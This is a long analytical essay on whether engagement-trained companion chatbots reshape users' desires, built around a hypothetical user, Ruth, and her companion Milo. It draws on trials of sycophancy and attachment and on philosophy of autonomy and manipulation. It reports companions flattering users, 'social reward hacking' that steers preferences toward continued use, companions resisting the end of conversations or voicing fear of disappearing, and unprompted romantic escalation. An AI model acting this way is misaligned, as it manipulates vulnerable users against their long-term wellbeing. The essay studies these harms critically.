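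These results are compatible if the relief companions provide wears off. Ruth could feel better after every chat with Milo but be as lonely at the end of the month as she was at the start, so she would have just as much reason to open the app.

### Wants about people, sex and the rest of life

The best evidence that a chatbot can alter what people want from one another comes from research on flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Most participants had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest were not given a chatbot. The researchers chose dilemmas in which someone was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that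 approval could cause harm.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to the chatbot and to people close to them. They were still more inclined to turn to people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those who had the affirming chatbot than among those who had the neutral one. The affirming-chatbot group was also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they did not spend less time with other people.

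Satisfaction seems to have fallen because participants compared people with the chatbot. With the neutral chatbot, participants felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI. With the affirming one, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the loss of satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single affirming conversation led participants to expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further.

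If Milo had this effect on Ruth, she might still see her sister every week but bring her fewer problems. That would be a modest change in what Ruth wants from her sister. Ibrahim's participants did not say they wanted fewer friends, and three weeks is too short to know whether the shift would grow or level off.

Participants in Ibrahim's trial felt increasingly understood by the affirming and neutral chatbots, while participants in Kirk's felt less understood over time. This may be because Ibrahim's participants discussed personal problems and were asked after each conversation, whereas Kirk's were asked once a week, and half of them had been debating policy. Feeling understood in the moment may also differ from feeling understood on reflection.

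The DeepMind trial found a related change after only five days. Participants whose chatbot had no personal information, or only a memory of earlier sessions, became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that starts with information about its user feels more like a machine, and so is harder to treat as a substitute for a person. They had not predicted this result, so another trial would need to confirm it.

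In Zhao's experiment, participants saw more people in person during the two weeks without AI, and some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas that they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. AI may have removed many small reasons to talk to someone without changing how much participants wanted company.

The evidence on romantic and sexual wants is mostly people's own accounts. Chen and Hiniker interviewed young adults who had all already dated a companion chatbot, so their study can't show whether the chatbot created the wish to do so. In Zhang's 12-month study, the share of continuing users who described a chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner rose only from 3.3% to 3.6%. Users therefore don't seem to have drifted towards romance in general, though so few people were involved that the study could have detected only a large change.

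*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. Many posts described comfort, exploring an identity or rehearsing a relationship. Others were complaints about conversations that turned romantic or sexual when the user did not want them to. It is unknown whether some of these users later came to want such conversations. Posters also described guilt, obligation and grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers selected posts partly by searching for words about attachment, distress and overuse, so the collection can't show how common any of these experiences is.

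Chat records show attachments in more detail, and the users in these three examples want quite different things from their companions. In an example from *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a companion called Alaric tends to answer a user with emotional support and care, which may reinforce the user's reliance on their romantic relationship. Another participant returned repeatedly to a character called Psychologist for advice about a girl he liked. As far as one can tell, he wanted the girl, and talking to the character had become his way of pursuing her. A third felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else.

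Users also steer their companions, which makes it harder to tell who is changing whom. When Ibrahim's team let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Kirk's tests with simulated users suggest that an ordinary model will readily become warmer or cooler on request. In a real app, Ruth would therefore partly decide how her companion behaved, and her choice on the first evening would affect what she was exposed to for the following month.

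None of these trials assigned people to use a romantic or sexual companion chatbot, or measured whether their wishes for a partner, a family or a career had changed. A month may also be too short for such wishes to change, since people tend to revise them over years.

### The dispute over addiction

De Freitas argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) that attachment theory helps explain users' bonds with companions. As Harvard's D3 Institute summarises the theory, people who are attached to someone want to stay close, feel distress when the person is lost or unavailable, turn to them for comfort, and draw enough security from them to explore the world. Kirk's trial measured something like this distress, and many users describe the comfort. There is much less evidence that companions give users the kind of security that helps them live more fully elsewhere.

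Sceptics can reply that people also miss a television series when it ends. Sadness at losing something pleasant doesn't prove a bond like a child's with a parent, and wanting something often isn't the same as being addicted to it. Namvarpour and colleagues describe one approach that separates frequent from problematic use by looking for harmful consequences, loss of control and the displacement of activities the person values. By that standard, a user who chats for two hours every evening but sleeps well and sees her friends doesn't have a problem.

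The most striking result in the sceptics' favour comes from a small trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which assigned 183 people either to text with a companion or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The companion had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. According to De Freitas's review, a follow-up four weeks after the trial found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Any pleasant daily activity can leave people wanting more of it, so without such a comparison researchers may mistake an ordinary habit for an effect specific to companions.

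Results varied among participants. Those who most wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This analysis is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed.

Kirk's results also fit addiction poorly in some respects. The most intense dose put people off, and the team found no harm to psychosocial health from the friendlier chatbots. The team suggests that displacement, in which heavy use crowds out healthier activities, may describe the risk better than severe dependency does. Zhao's experiment offers a rough test of whether people can control their use. Among participants who were told to stop using AI assistants for two weeks and completed the study, about a fifth used one anyway, despite standing to lose an $80 bonus.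 Since most people in that trial used AI mainly for practical tasks, deadlines may explain many of these lapses better than craving does.

The sceptics are right that nobody has yet shown a distinct addiction to companion chatbots, but the trials are poorly suited to ruling one out in a small minority of users. They mostly recruited ordinary adults, limited conversations to a few minutes and lasted no more than a month. Phang and colleagues' analysis of more than three million ChatGPT conversations suggests that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. The average effect across a thousand volunteers could be near zero even if a few such people were in serious trouble.

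The dispute also matters less here because a company could profit from wants that fall far short of addiction. If a relationship-seeking Milo makes Ruth slightly more inclined to open the app than a reserved Milo would have, it has changed what she wants, even if no clinician would be concerned about her.

### The missing trial

None of these trials varied the objective on which a chatbot was trained. Kirk's team altered a model's activations, Ibrahim's altered its instructions, and Akbulut's altered the information it received about the user. Phang's trial varied the form and subject of the conversations. Other trials compared a companion with word games or took AI assistants away. The trials show how people respond to a given behaviour that someone chose in advance.

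Chai and Meta varied the reward but did not report whether users became more attached or felt sadder when they stopped using the chatbots.

A company could combine the two designs fairly easily. It would randomly assign new users to chatbots trained for engagement, for helpfulness or for neither, and ask everyone the questions Kirk's participants answered about liking, sadness and future companionship. It would also need a group with no chatbot, to show whether any difference arose because one version strengthened a want or because another weakened it.

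A cheaper test, which needs no users, is to score a model's replies before and after engagement training on the scale Kirk's team used to place existing models. If training moved the model from a dose of about 0 to about 0.5, there would be good reason to expect the effects the trial found at that dose. If training instead made the model funnier or more cryptic, the trial would be much weaker evidence of what engagement training does to people.

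## When a desire shaped by a chatbot is the user's own

Even if a trial showed that engagement training makes people want their companion chatbots more, it would not settle whether the new desire is any less their own. Suppose that in January Ruth ended most evenings by ringing her sister. Her companion chatbot, Milo, then began to suggest a chat at bedtime, because such suggestions had brought other users back. By April she rings her sister less and looks forward to the bedtime chat from mid-afternoon. She says she is glad of this, Milo has not lied to her, and she could delete the app at any time.

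### Desires that form in relationships

Schiller and colleagues hold a relational view of the self, in which a person's preferences arise from dealings with others and keep changing with them. They therefore think the obvious complaint, that Ruth had desires of her own and Milo interfered with them, gets the self wrong. They take from Freud the idea that human desire has no set object, so becoming a particular person partly means finding things to desire and tying them together over time. If that is right, Ruth's wish to ring her sister also came from a relationship and was no more hers by nature than her wish to talk to Milo.

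Ruth ordinarily finds out what she wants by trying things and seeing how other people react. Schiller and colleagues are concerned that a chatbot may predict or elicit a want before she has done this. It would then take over part of the process, which is why they describe the self as "intercepted".

It could lock Ruth into her current preferences. Suppose that in January she enjoys complaining about work and avoids talking about her father. Milo learns this, raises work every evening and never mentions her father, and each pleasant chat confirms the pattern. A year later she might be ready to talk about him, but nothing in these conversations would lead her to find out. Schiller and colleagues call the result the "essentialist self 2.0", because the system treats her current preferences as her nature.

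Or it could exploit changes in her preferences. Milo tries the bedtime chat, then a story they write together, then a little jealousy when she mentions a date. He repeats whatever she responds to and moves on when she tires of it. Ruth changes a good deal, but mostly in ways that bring her back to the app. The paper suggests that a mixture of the two approaches might be the most effective commercially. The simulated recommender that steered people towards more predictable preferences was already something of a mixture, since it changed them in ways that made them easier to cater for.

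These are different harms. In the first case Ruth loses desires she might have developed, and in the second she acquires desires she would not otherwise have had. A study that measured only new desires would miss the first harm.

The relational view also makes the complaint against Milo harder to state. If relationships make the self, then Milo is one more relationship, and Ruth has no self apart from her relationships that it could have corrupted. Schiller and colleagues say that influences need not be equally good for people, but they offer no rule for telling the good ones from the bad.

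### Friends, novels and advertising

Ruth's sister has been shaping her desires since childhood. Lovers pick up each other's tastes, and a novel can make someone want to move to Paris. Advertisers are paid to shape what people want. If all these influences are acceptable, what is wrong with Milo's?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about advertising. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) recounts, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to someone whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp later argued that advertising can be manipulative when it works by means other than giving information. Robert Arrington argued that it very rarely is, and Michael Phillips collected evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. A defender of companion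 chatbots could likewise argue that critics overestimate their power, since most effects in the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots were a few points on a 100-point scale.

Saying that outside influence is unavoidable anyway is a weaker defence, as an example from the encyclopedia shows. Jones is on a crowded subway train, where he is bound to bump into people. He uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the shove.

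So critics need to explain what makes Milo's influence more like the shove. They usually point to four features, some more important than others.

Milo's influence on Ruth is more personalised than an advertisement's, but the difference is only one of degree. Ruth's sister also tailors what she says to Ruth, drawing on decades of knowledge about her. If tailoring alone made influence illegitimate, the influence of the people closest to us would be the least legitimate.

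The ability to generate and test endless approaches is also mostly a matter of degree, since advertisers run tests too. A forum post, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, uses a measure called performative power, a firm's ability to change the people who take part in its platform. Ruth's sister has almost none, because she can't try out a remark on a million other women first. Whether anyone notices the tactic is harder to place on a scale. At an advertising agency, somebody has to think of the pitch and somebody has to approve it, and either of them may be ashamed of it, whereas training can find a tactic and spread it without anyone noticing. Social media feeds already worked this way, but friends and novelists don't.

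A partner with no standpoint of its own differs in kind from a friend. Ruth's sister has evenings of her own and is sometimes bored by stories about Ruth's boss. Ruth learns from that boredom how she looks to somebody else. Schiller and colleagues, drawing on Sartre, argue that people partly become themselves by learning how others see them, even when what they learn makes them ashamed. Milo responds from "within" Ruth's perspective. He can be made to argue, but he has nothing at stake. A diary has no standpoint either, and few people worry that diaries corrupt desire, but Milo's lack of one matters more because training also steers him.

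The steering comes from the commercial goal. This differs from advertising in degree, since both exist to sell something, though people can usually recognise an advertisement and discount it. Ruth knows that a company earns money from Milo, but nothing marks the bedtime suggestion as a line that training favoured because it brings people back. A therapist has a similar conflict of interest and is subject to professional rules for that reason. The difference from friendship is one of kind. Ruth's sister may have selfish reasons for wanting Ruth's company, but she does want it, whereas the firm behind Milo wants Ruth to use the app. Most of these features have precedents, but it is hard to think of one for an intimate partner with no life of its own whose manner a seller can keep adjusting.

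A suspicious influence can still produce a desire that Ruth has good reason to keep, so none of this settles whether her desire is her own. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a desire is a person's own.

### Whether she approves of the desire

The best-known test comes from a 1971 essay by Harry Frankfurt, summarised and quoted in Pomona College's course notes. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He illustrates this with two kinds of drug addict. The unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him, and when it does, he can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. His will isn't free, because he would crave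 the drug whatever he thought about it, but Frankfurt holds that he still takes it "freely and of his own free will".

If Ruth wished she could stop wanting to talk to Milo, she would resemble the unwilling addict. Because she is glad of the desire, it counts as her own on this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), strict versions of the approach treat the origin of the approving attitude as irrelevant, so it doesn't matter how Ruth came to be glad.

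That is a serious weakness if Milo helped shape her approval. Suppose he tells her every night that this is her time, that she has earned it, and that people who disapprove have never been lonely. The same conversations then produce both the desire and her approval of it. Holton uses hypnosis to make this objection in his lecture notes *Free Will XII*. If a hypnotist implants a second-order desire and you bring your other desires into line with it, you hardly seem free. Requiring a third-order desire that approves of the second doesn't solve the problem, because the hypnotist could implant that too, and the same is true of every higher level. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, concludes more generally that appealing to higher levels of desire can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced those levels too.

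Frankfurt later tried to stop the regress by appealing to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explain as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. This may work for people arguing with themselves, but it works badly for people using companion chatbots, because a chatbot that is good at soothing people will remove their restlessness whether or not they had good reason to feel it.

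Changing what people endorse doesn't require hypnosis. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite experiments in which researchers secretly altered the record of preferences participants had just stated, and the participants often adjusted their views to match. A companion that tells Ruth she has always loved their bedtime chats could have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

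The test is still useful if Ruth wishes she didn't want Milo. That is strong evidence that the desire isn't her own, because she feels this way despite the app's many chances to influence her. Her approval is weaker evidence that the desire is her own. It would count for more if it rested on something she valued before she installed the app, or if it survived a month away from Milo and a frank talk with her sister.

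### How the desire came about

John Christman instead examines the desire's history. He sets three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). First, she did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

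Ruth may have noticed that she was growing fonder of the bedtime chat, but she could not have paid attention to the whole process, because she could not see the training that made such suggestions more common. Whether the desire is her own therefore depends on what she would have done had she known. Suppose someone had told her in January that Milo would suggest bedtime chats because they bring people back, and that by April she would probably be ringing her sister less. The desire is her own if she would not have minded, but not if she would have switched the suggestions off, however contented she is now.

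One reason to consult the January Ruth is that Milo has not yet influenced her. But she may be a poor judge of something she hasn't tried. Plenty of opera lovers would once have resisted becoming one, and nobody thinks their love of opera is any less their own. (The objective that judges a system by the user's initial preferences has the same problem.) The April Ruth has tried it, but Milo has influenced her by then. Christman's second condition is supposed to deal with this, since a companion that calmed every doubt would inhibit reflection, but it is hard to say how much calming is too much.

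Related theories, also described in the encyclopedia's entry on autonomy, focus on whether a person can still question her own attitudes. On these theories, someone whose upbringing had removed that ability would be governed by her "programmers". This gives a sign that is easier to observe. If Ruth's sister tells her she looks exhausted, and Ruth thinks it over and cuts back for a week, her judgement is working. If she takes the remark straight to Milo and comes away with a reason to ignore it, there is more cause for concern.

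Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes how people can stop wanting something because they can't have it, without realising that this is the reason. The fox in the fable, for example, can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive. He contrasts this process with character planning, in which people deliberately teach themselves to want what they can have.

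Ruth's sister still answers the phone, so Elster's test gives no reason to doubt that Ruth's preference for Milo is her own. It would if her sister had started working nights in February and Ruth had then decided that their calls were always rather dull. One could check by restoring the option. If her sister went back to working days and Ruth resumed the calls, her preference for Milo had probably been sour grapes. The test suits companions less well than it first appears to, because Elster was concerned with options that disappear and an app adds one. But adding one option can contribute to the loss of another. If Ruth rings less often, her sister may stop expecting her calls, and in a year Ruth may be adapting to a loss that the app helped to cause.

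### Manipulation without a manipulator

Another approach is to ask whether the influence was manipulative, whatever Ruth thinks of the result. One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, the way people imagine subliminal advertising does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation points out that this definition is very strict. Guilt trips and nagging don't bypass reason completely, yet most people would call them manipulative. Under this definition, Milo's suggestion clearly isn't manipulative, because Ruth hears it, considers it and agrees.

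Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. By this definition Ruth's case is mixed, because she can see the suggestion but not the reason she receives it. The definition also fits guilt trips poorly, since a companion that claims to be hurt when she leaves is manipulating her openly. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) therefore drops the requirement of secrecy, and describes manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing a person's preferences without their permission.

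The word "deliberate" is hard to apply to a chatbot. On the most influential account, as *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes it, manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. This makes sense for a human manipulator. In Ruth's case, though, the company chose to reward return visits and may never have read the bedtime suggestion, and it is doubtful that the language model has any view about which desires are proper. The effect on Ruth may therefore look exactly like manipulation without anyone having meant to manipulate her.

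A definition by Alan Strudler, which the encyclopedia also quotes, fits Ruth's case better. On his view, a person is manipulated if a chain of events changes her behaviour and has the desired effect only because she is unaware of the chain. Somebody has to want the effect, and the company does want Ruth to come back, even if nobody there chose the bedtime suggestion as the means. To test whether the definition applies, a company could tell half its users why their companion makes its suggestions and see whether they still accept them. If Ruth learned the reason and went on enjoying her bedtime chats, Strudler's description would not apply to her. The result may well differ from user to user, as reactions did when Yun and colleagues showed people their companion's strategies.

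### Choosing how to change

The tests so far judge Ruth's desire after it has formed, whereas research on AI and preference change has mostly asked what designers should do beforehand. Part of the difficulty is measurement. Ashton and Franklin write that once people have used an adaptive system for some time, nobody can know whether it is serving them well or has changed what they want to match what it provides. That may be too strong where a company has a randomised comparison group.

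*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) proposes also considering people's meta-preferences, which concern what preferences they would like to have, much as in Frankfurt, and their preference-change preferences, which concern how their preferences change. Ruth might be happy to become someone who needs less company in the evenings, but object if this happened because an app made her calls to her sister seem dull by comparison. The paper treats learning and character planning as acceptable ways to change preferences, and manipulation and induced addiction as unacceptable. It follows an argument that people can't properly understand why they have a preference if they were unaware of the process that produced it.

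A companion could ask about this at the start. Ruth could say that she wants help sleeping and no encouragement to depend on the app, and her answer would carry some weight because it came before the influence. Holton's hypnosis example shows why permission matters. Someone who pays a hypnotist to remove her craving for cigarettes acts freely when she later doesn't smoke, even though the hypnotist caused the change. But Ruth's answer on the first evening can't settle the matter permanently, and if Milo keeps asking, her later answers will reflect months of talking to him. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Ruth feels faintly that she ought to read more in the evenings, Milo needn't refuse to talk to her.

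In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) widen the question from single preferences to the whole relationship. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, has usually assumed that people's goals are stable and exist independently of the system. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the system and user influence each other. They worry about "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term reward, such as longer conversations, but harm the user's long-term wellbeing. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. Limiting the definition to short-term reward is probably too narrow, since a reward for use over many months could favour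 the same behaviour.

Kirk and colleagues organise the problem around three psychological needs. For competence, the question is whether Milo should give Ruth what she wants tonight or challenge her for the sake of what she could become. For autonomy, it is how she can make her own choices when the relationship keeps reshaping her preferences. For relatedness, the need to feel connected, it is how to weigh Milo's company against her sister's. These needs give designers something to check besides Ruth's approval, such as whether she can still calm herself down without the app. They don't provide a test for when her desire is her own, and Kirk and colleagues concede that legitimate preference change is hard to distinguish from undue influence.

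Its practical proposal, which combines endorsement with history, is that systems should help people recognise patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse on reflection if they knew about them. That seems right, but the company would have to monitor Ruth's state of mind closely, and it could use the same information to keep her on the chatbot.

### The case for companions

People who have AI companions often find this discussion condescending. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people in relationships with general-purpose chatbots, using nearly 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. The communities asked the researchers not to call them "users" because they felt the word belittled their experiences.

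Five of the thirteen interviewees valued having somewhere to talk without judgement. Three described self-development, and three said the companion had helped them work through trauma. Eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD, and many of them saw this as a key reason the relationship suited them. One said it had made them more social with other people. Despite their misgivings, Schiller and colleagues also cite research in which some people felt safer exploring sexual fantasies with a companion than with a human. If Ruth were unsure whether she was attracted to women, she could try out the idea with Milo before raising it with anyone who might gossip, and she might well understand her own desires better afterwards.

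Some participants in the study wrote instructions that set their companion's character. Others preferred to discover it gradually and were reluctant to control it. Both groups helped make the companion that influenced them, so it is hard to see them as passive victims. Several had moved their companion to a rival company's service after updates they disliked, so a user's attachment doesn't always benefit the company whose model produced it.

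Relational theories of autonomy can support part of this case. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* observes that autonomy can't require people to create their desires out of nothing, because then nobody would be autonomous. It requires only that they can assess their desires critically. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes theories on which relationships are one cause of autonomy from theories on which they are part of what autonomy is. Some relational theories stress self-respect and self-trust. Someone whose family has always told her that her feelings are wrong might gain both from a chatbot that responds to them as legitimate, and would then be better able to govern herself.

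However, none of the interviewees in the same study had set out to find a romantic partner. In some cases the chatbot began the romance by suddenly calling the person "wife" or calling itself their boyfriend. Some companions resisted ending a conversation or expressed fear of disappearing, and this often strengthened the bond. One participant gave up a religion and attributed the change to the companion's influence. People can choose a companion's character and still be changed by it in ways they had not planned. This also happens with human partners, and the participant who left a religion may have had good reasons.

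The thirteen interviewees belonged to such communities and volunteered to take part, so they are likely to be happier with their companions than people who deleted the app. Their accounts are good evidence that some people use companions thoughtfully and endorse the result, but not of how often this happens or how much of the endorsement came from the companion.

Even so, a critic can't dismiss Ruth's approval merely because something influenced it, since that is true of all approval, or because being fond of a chatbot seems odd. The critic would need a more specific reason, such as evidence that Milo had argued her out of her doubts, or that her enthusiasm fades when she learns why Milo suggests their chats.
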